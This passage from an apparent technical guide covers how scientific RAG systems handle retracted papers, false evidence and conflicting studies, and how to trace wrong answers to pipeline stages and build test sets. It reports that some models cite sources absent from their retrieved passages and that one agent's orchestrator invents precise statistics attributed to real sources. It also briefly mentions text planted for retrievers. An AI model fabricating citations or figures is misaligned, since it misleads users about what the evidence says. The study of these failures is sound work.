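The same study suggests a simple remedy. Three papers in its comparison set turned out to have titles beginning with "RETRACTED:", and the models recognized the retraction in eight of nine attempts. OpenScholar attaches the title to every passage, so updating the titles in its collection would add the warning to the generator's input. Nine attempts are very few, but it is evidently much easier for a model to use a written warning than to recall a retraction it may have read about in training.

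Asking a model to judge whether a paper is sound doesn't work as a replacement. When Thelwall asked language models to look for clear errors in thousands of ordinary published articles, Gemma 3 reported errors in 97% to 100% of them, depending on the journal. A filter based on its judgment would discard almost the whole collection.

#### Checking when the answer is written

A system can check for retractions just before writing by sending the DOIs of the retrieved papers to a retraction database. If it gives ten passages to its generator, it has at most ten papers to look up, which is far easier than continually rechecking 45 million papers. It can then replace any retracted papers with others from further down the ranking. If the user asks about a retracted paper by name, the system should keep it and add a warning.

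Better retraction data can greatly reduce the number of retracted papers a system cites. Consensus added data from several sources, and when MIT Technology Review repeated its test in August 2025, it cited 5 retracted papers, down from 18. No list of retractions is complete, though. Publishers mark retractions in different ways, and unmarked copies remain on preprint servers and other websites. Ivan Oransky, who cofounded the Retraction Watch database, avoids calling it comprehensive because accurate records require people to enter every case by hand.

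Tools can also behave differently from their developers' descriptions. Ai2 told MIT Technology Review that its tool didn't automatically detect retractions, yet the tool flagged one in a test by the librarian Aaron Tay. The test, described in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, used a well-publicized 2020 paper on mentorship, so the tool may have found a warning in the retrieved text. One such success doesn't show that a tool checks every paper.

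*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for how well a system handles retractions:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support)

An answer with ten supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper without a warning, scores 0.9. Because retractions are rare, a system that cites broadly would score about 0.998 by the paper's estimate, even if it ignores them. At that rate, about 2% of answers with ten citations would rely on a retracted paper. The average understates the risk in disputed subjects and those prone to fraud, where retractions are concentrated. A useful test therefore needs questions from such subjects.

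### False or altered evidence

Many false papers are never retracted. SciRerankBench uses the counterfactual passages described earlier to test whether rerankers can handle altered facts. Li and colleagues gave models retrieved examples with wrong labels to test the effect on the models' output. One of their tasks was BioNLI, in which a model judges whether one biomedical statement follows from another.

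| Retrieved examples | BioNLI score |
|---|---|
| All labels correct | 91.2 |
| 20% of labels wrong | 87.6 |
| 80% wrong | 60.1 |
| All wrong | 58.5 |
| No retrieval | 63.2 |

A few wrong labels did little damage, but when most were wrong, the model did worse than without retrieval. The effect was very different on other tasks. On PharmKG, which covers links between biomedical entities, the model scored 98.0 with correct labels and 97.6 when all were wrong. It also scored 97.6 without any examples, so even correctly labeled examples added only 0.4 points.

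Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 correct the mislabeled examples before the model used them. This raised the BioNLI score from 58.5 to 72.8, closing about 44% of the gap to the score with correct labels. However, a wrong label is easier to define than a false finding in a trial report, and GPT-4 can't recover a trial's true result if the published numbers are wrong.

In *DRNoise* (2026), research agents often adopted the conclusion of one plausible but false document on tasks they had previously solved correctly, even though the available records still contained the right answer. People can also plant text written specifically for a retriever to find. *DRNoise* recommends checking direct claims against the underlying records. For example, if a retrieved page states that vitamin D halves the number of people who catch infections, the counts in the 2025 analysis give good reason to doubt it,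 since 48.9% of people on vitamin D had at least one infection, compared with 49.6% on a placebo.

Another approach is to score credibility as well as relevance, based on factors such as study design and risk of bias. But adding the two scores can still rank a retracted paper above a sound one. Suppose a retracted trial has a relevance of 0.95 and a credibility of 0, and a sound trial has 0.70 and 0.80. Adding 0.2 times credibility to relevance gives the retracted trial 0.95 and the sound one 0.86. It makes more sense to exclude retracted papers by a fixed rule and use the credibility score to choose among the others.

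### When sound studies disagree

Sound studies can reach different conclusions by chance, or because they tested different people or doses. Martineau and colleagues report that, of five pooled analyses of vitamin D trials published before 2017, two found significant protection and three didn't.

A generator that receives conflicting passages can choose one, blend them into a vague compromise or report both. The support checks described earlier don't reward reporting both. In *DRNoise*, one of the conflicting documents was false, and the agents often chose the wrong side. That result doesn't show how agents handle a conflict between two honest studies, where there may be no right side.

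Blending results can also count the same evidence several times. The three vitamin D odds ratios average 0.91, but this average means little because each update reuses earlier trials. The 2021 and 2025 analyses both report an odds ratio of 0.70 for daily doses of 10 to 25 µg, with the same interval and ten trials each. These are almost certainly the same trials, so the second result adds no evidence. For the same reason, "two of three analyses found a benefit" is a poor summary.

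Some disagreements disappear when the answer gives the details of each study. For example, the odds ratios of 0.30 and 0.98 for very deficient people no longer seem to conflict once the answer mentions that the first covers only daily and weekly doses. The generator can include these details only if the passages contain them, which is another reason to store tables with their captions and headings.

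### Choosing safeguards

Each of the main safeguards catches a different problem:

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction lookup before writing | Papers with a recorded retraction | False papers without a notice, and retracted trials included in a review |
| Publication date beside each passage | An old analysis when a newer one is also present | A newer analysis that the search didn't find |
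| Study type beside each passage | A small or observational study presented as equal to a pooled analysis of trials | A pooled analysis of weak or selectively published trials |
| Required statement of disagreement | Conflict among the retrieved passages | Conflict with papers outside the prompt |

A small new trial shouldn't automatically override a large older analysis just because it was published later. For reviews, the date of the last search is more informative than the publication date. The search for the 2025 analysis covered trials up to April 30, 2024, so a trial from 2025 could add to it.

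Study type is also a limited guide to a paper's reliability. Jolliffe and colleagues found signs that small trials with unfavorable results may be missing from the published record, and partly for that reason rated the quality of the evidence as moderate. They also couldn't get data from three of the six new trials, at least one of which reported a benefit. A system that only labels the paper "pooled analysis of 40 trials" leaves out both warnings.

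An instruction to report disagreement works best after a separate search for updates. When the reranker selects a review, the system can look for later papers that cite it and have a similar title, which would lead from the 2017 analysis to the later two. With all three in the prompt, a good answer might be:

> Any benefit of vitamin D is probably small. The latest of three related analyses, from 2025, pooled 40 trials and found an odds ratio of 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.00), so vitamin D may have no effect (Passage 1). The 2017 and 2021 analyses found slightly larger, statistically significant benefits (Passages 2 and 3). The three analyses are not independent because they share many trials.

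## Tracing a wrong answer to the stage that caused it

A wrong answer rarely shows which stage failed. For example, the system might report that nobody has tested vitamin D in nursing homes when such a trial exists. The repair depends on whether the collection lacks the trial, the search missed it, the reranker dropped it, or the generator didn't use it.

### Five questions to ask in order

Finding the fault requires a saved record of the run, including the candidates and their ranks, the final prompt and the answer. Asking the same question again isn't a substitute, because the system may behave differently.

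| Question | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the paper in the collection? | Look up its DOI and read the stored text | No entry, only an abstract, or a garbled result |
| Is the right passage among the 100 retrieved? | Look for it in the saved candidates | It is absent, or only the paper's introduction appears |
| Did the reranker keep it? | Compare its rank with the cut-off, then look for it in the prompt | It ranks 14th when the system keeps ten |
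| Did the generator use it? | Compare the answer with the passage | The answer omits or contradicts the result |
| Did the citation land on it? | Open the passage cited for the sentence | The sentence is right, but its number points to another passage |

The third test includes the prompt because a passage the reranker keeps can still fail to reach the generator, for example if the software shortens a long prompt. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this a packing failure and counts it separately from retrieval and generation failures.

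If an answer depends on many passages, a yes-or-no check for the evidence isn't enough, because a stage may keep only some of it. *RAGExplorer* (2026) classes the error as a retrieval failure when less than 70% of the necessary evidence is within the range it reranks. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) reports the share of the right papers that remained in PaperQA2 after the search, after a cut-off at rank 30, after reranking and among the final citations. Letting the system follow citations between papers raised this share at every stage.

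Repairing the earliest fault first makes sense, but identifying the stage at fault is harder than it looks in the table. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, examined 377 wrong answers about financial, legal and medical documents by hand. They traced 77 to how the software split the documents, 161 to retrieval, 46 to reranking and 93 to generation. Their automatic method chose the same stage only 57.8% of the time, and it attributed errors to generation too often (122 times). A builder who relied on it might have rewritten the prompt when the fault was in retrieval.

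A system can answer correctly even when one of its stages is faulty. In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) used language models to label every stage in 1,500 runs of five open-source systems. At least one stage was faulty in 551 runs, but 202 of those still produced a correct answer. Of the 357 wrong answers, 71% had a fault before the generator. Some correct answers are therefore worth tracing too, because the same fault may make the next answer wrong.

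Naveed and colleagues also built RAGLog, a tool that uses a system's logs to find faulty stages without reference answers. It found 78% of the faulty stages, and 68% of its flags were right. At about half a cent per run, it is a cheap way to choose which runs to read, but too many of its flags are wrong to rely on it alone.

### Giving the generator the right passage

A substitution test shows whether the generator could have answered correctly with better evidence:

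1. Replace the lowest-ranked passage in the saved prompt with the correct one, and leave everything else unchanged.
2. Run the original and altered prompts ten times each, because a single improvement could be chance.
3. If the answer is still wrong, remove all the other passages and try again.

If including the correct passage among the retrieved ones fixes the answer, the error arose before the generator. If the answer improves only when the model gets the correct passage alone, the other passages are distracting it, and a stricter reranker or a smaller k may help. If the answer is still wrong, the problem is probably the prompt or the model.

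A similar test works for the reranker. If the retriever missed the passage, adding it to the candidates shows whether the reranker would have kept it. If the reranker drops it, improving the retriever alone won't fix the answer.

Joren and colleagues found that even leading models sometimes answered wrongly when the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer the question. Some of these errors occurred because the model failed to combine facts or do arithmetic. In other cases, the reference answer conflicted with the source, so it helps to check the reference answer before attributing an error to the model. They couldn't determine the cause in a substantial number of cases.

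### An error budget

An error budget estimates how much each repair would improve the whole system. The figures here are invented. Suppose the retriever finds the right passage for 90% of questions, the reranker keeps it 85% of the time, and the generator then uses it correctly 90% of the time:

0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.69

| Change | Calculation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 | 69% |
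| Reranker keeps 95% | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 | 77% |
| Retriever finds 95% | 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 | 73% |

Improving the reranker helps more here mainly because it can improve by ten percentage points instead of five. A one-point gain helps about equally at either stage.

The calculation assumes that a single passage contains the answer to each question and that each percentage covers only the cases that got through the previous stage. The reranker's 85%, for example, is a share of the passages that the retriever found. The calculation also assumes that improving one stage leaves the others' rates unchanged. This is optimistic, because the extra passages that a better search finds may be harder to rank or interpret.

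Repairing the earlier stages can shift some errors to the generator. Correct answers rose from 73.3% to 82.8% of 3,108 questions after Leung and colleagues split documents at sentence boundaries instead of at a fixed length and passed more passages to the generator. According to their automatic method, errors before the generator fell from 560 to 246, while generation errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288. Some questions that had failed earlier probably now reached the generator and failed there.

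The last assumption is that the system never answers correctly without the passage. Naveed and colleagues tested something close to this by removing the necessary evidence from the search results in 60 runs that had previously worked. In ten of them, the judges found no retrieval fault, presumably because other passages still contained enough information. The system answered incorrectly in 49 of the remaining 50, so the assumption nearly always held in this test. It will fail when a generator answers from memory.

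A fuller budget includes m, the share of questions that the generator answers correctly without the passage:

correct answers = s·u + (1 − s)·m

Here s is the share of questions for which the passage reaches the generator (0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765), and u is the share of those questions that the generator answers correctly (0.90). With an invented m of 0.40, the system gets 78% right instead of 69%, and improving the reranker adds 4.5 points instead of 8. The simpler budget is still better for answers that need a supporting citation, because an answer from memory has no retrieved passage to cite.

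### A medical evaluation of each stage

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) measured the stages separately. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each answered 200 questions with and without retrieval, giving 800 answers. Half the questions came from real patients and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgments about the answers.

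The retriever, MedCPT, supplied 16 passages per question from sources including PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines and medical textbooks. A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one of the statements a correct answer had to include. The experts then checked which passages each model cited, whether its statements were true, and how many of the required statements it covered.

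| Stage | Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Passages that were relevant | 22% | 22% |
| Retrieval | Questions with no relevant passage | 31% | 31% |
| Retrieval | Essential statements with support in the passages | 33% | 33% |
| Selection | Cited passages that were relevant | 41% | 43% |
| Selection | Relevant passages that the model cited | 49% | 28% |
| Writing | Answers without a factual error, no retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
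| Writing | Answers without a factual error, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |

The retrieval figures are the same for both models because both received the same passages. Retrieval looks like the weakest stage, since two-thirds of the essential statements had no support in any passage. In one case, a patient asked whether poison ivy spreads between people. The search returned pages about the comic book character Poison Ivy, and Llama then described the character.

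The drop in GPT-4o's accuracy is less certain. It amounts to 12 answers out of 200, which could be chance, and experts often disagreed about whether a statement was true. Their agreement (Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect) was 0.51 on whether a statement was true and 0.76 on whether a passage was relevant. But the same expert judged all four answers to a question, which makes the comparison between systems fairer than the 0.51 suggests.

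The budget's last assumption fails badly here. With retrieval, GPT-4o covered 62.1% of the essential statements that no passage supported and 71.7% of those whose supporting passage it cited, so it evidently knew much of the material already. A builder who checked only the final answers could easily have missed how poor the search was.

Both models also cited sources that weren't among the passages. These made up 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's, and the team couldn't verify 77% of Llama's. Accepting only passage numbers as citations, as OpenScholar does, would have prevented this.

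#### Filtering passages and rewriting questions

Kim and colleagues then tried two fixes. They trained a Llama model on the experts' judgments to discard irrelevant passages, and they had the answering model draft an answer, which became the new search query. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on five sets of exam questions with 32 retrieved passages.

| Test set | No retrieval | Standard retrieval | Filtering | Rewriting | Both |
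|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 70.2% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 64.2% | 60.2% | 61.8% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 63.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 21.8% |

Together, the two repairs beat standard retrieval on four of the five sets. Kim and colleagues emphasize the 12-point gain on MedMCQA, but standard retrieval alone provided 9.2 of those points. MedQA is better evidence for the repairs, because standard retrieval lowered accuracy there and the repairs more than reversed the loss. With GPT-4o, the best settings beat no retrieval by 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, but did not improve accuracy on the other three sets.

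Both repairs have drawbacks. In a test against the experts' labels, the filter kept only 66% of the relevant passages, and 41% of what it kept was irrelevant. Rewriting found more passages that the filter marked as relevant (32% instead of 13%), but a query made from a wrong first answer may bias the search toward passages that agree with it. The same can happen when a system searches for a source for an unsupported claim.

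### Where research agents go wrong

Research agents are harder to diagnose because information passes through several models before it reaches the report. Hirsch and colleagues studied three open-source systems in which searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from them, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. One of the three, MS-Agent, also has a reporter that writes the chapters.

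Their method compares each agent's output with the input it received, so an agent that faithfully repeats an earlier agent's error isn't blamed for it. The method counts unsupported statements, missing or incomplete citations, and sentences that rely on input without a citation. The table shows the share of sampled sentences that a language model judged to contain a mistake, across 20 research questions.

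| | AI-Q (Nvidia) | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | None | 61.6% | None |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Citation recall of final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Final errors traced to orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

Summarizing one document at a time seems much safer than merging several. AI-Q's searcher combines all the documents found for a query, while the other two systems' searchers summarize each document separately. Only 3.8% of the short extracts that AI-Q's searcher copied had mistakes. Model quality also matters. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model throughout, and 95% of the errors in its final reports were unsupported statements. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attributed it to a real source.

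AI-Q's researcher agent made the most mistakes but accounted for only 14.8% of the errors in final reports. One reason is that many of its notes never reach the report. Another is that Hirsch and colleagues trace each error backwards from the final report and stop at the first agent whose output doesn't match its input. If the researcher and the orchestrator both mishandle a sentence, they attribute the error to the orchestrator. Leung and colleagues' annotators chose the earliest faulty stage instead, so the two studies' percentages aren't comparable.

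The diagnosis suggested two simple repairs for AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the cited pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. On 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the extracts and to 69.6% with the instruction. Both repairs are promising, but each average has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the gains could be due to chance.

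One way to find the step that caused a wrong answer is to repair a step and run the agent again, but this can point to the wrong step. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, changed a fact in the documents an agent retrieved at a known step, let the agent continue, and tested whether several methods could find that step. For 51 failures that began at the second step, a language model reading the record of the run found the step 49% of the time. Repairing one step while keeping the others fixed found it 59% of the time, which wasn't significantly better.

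Letting the agent redo everything after the repaired step was right only 14% of the time, probably because the test tried the first step first. Restarting from there also replaces the faulty second step, so the answer improves and the first step looks like the cause. All these methods had access to the correct answer, so they would probably do worse on a real user's question.

### Building a small test set

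A team can start with 60 questions, 50 answerable and 10 unanswerable, and expand to 600 in the same proportions if it needs to measure smaller changes. The answerable questions should come from likely users and include some that can be answered from one paper and some that require several. At 20 minutes per question, labeling takes about 20 hours for the small set and 200 for the large one.

A subject specialist should record the points a correct answer must make and every passage that supports them. These labels mustn't come from the system's own ranking, because that made SciRet's comparison circular. A second specialist should label a sample independently, and a third can settle disagreements. A developer can then trace the failures, which requires more knowledge of the pipeline than of medicine.

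Students may be a poor substitute for specialists when checking question-answer pairs. In *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models*, doctors and medical students removed unsuitable pairs from a partly machine-written set. Two doctors rejected 27% and 36% of the pairs they checked, and two students rejected 51% and 48%. The groups checked different pairs, so these rates aren't directly comparable, but the doctors also agreed with each other more often (an F1 of 0.91 compared with 0.78).

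The unanswerable questions should resemble real ones closely enough to tempt the system. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the documents didn't mention whether a company had raised money in December 2018, and the model answered that it had raised none. Useful types for vitamin D include:

- a question about a dose that no trial in the collection has tested
- a question about an outcome that the relevant trial didn't measure
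- an answerable question whose supporting papers the team has temporarily removed from the collection

The last type also gives an estimate of m for the budget, because any correct answer must come from memory or luck. Someone first has to check that no remaining paper answers the question.

The table shows approximate 95% confidence intervals for invented results. The last row compares two versions of a system on the same questions. On the small set, the new version corrects six answers and spoils two, and on the large set it corrects 60 and spoils 20.

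| Result | 50 answerable, 10 unanswerable | 500 answerable, 100 unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| 69% of answerable questions correct | 56% to 82% | 65% to 73% |
| 30% of unanswerable questions answered anyway | 11% to 60% | 22% to 40% |
| New version 8 points better | 3 points worse to 19 better | 5 to 11 points better |

The team can find a dominant fault with the small set of 50 questions, because a system with 69% accuracy gets about 15 of them wrong. If 11 of those errors occur at the retriever, the team knows to start there. But 50 questions are too few to confirm the 8-point improvement predicted in the budget for a better reranker. Error rates for later stages are even less certain, because they are based only on the questions that passed the earlier stages.

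The team should keep some questions hidden until it has finished adjusting the system. *Aviary* (2024) reports that the developers held back 49 of the 248 questions in LitQA2, a question set about scientific papers, for testing. At 69% accuracy, a score from 49 questions has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a team choosing between similar systems should hold back several hundred.
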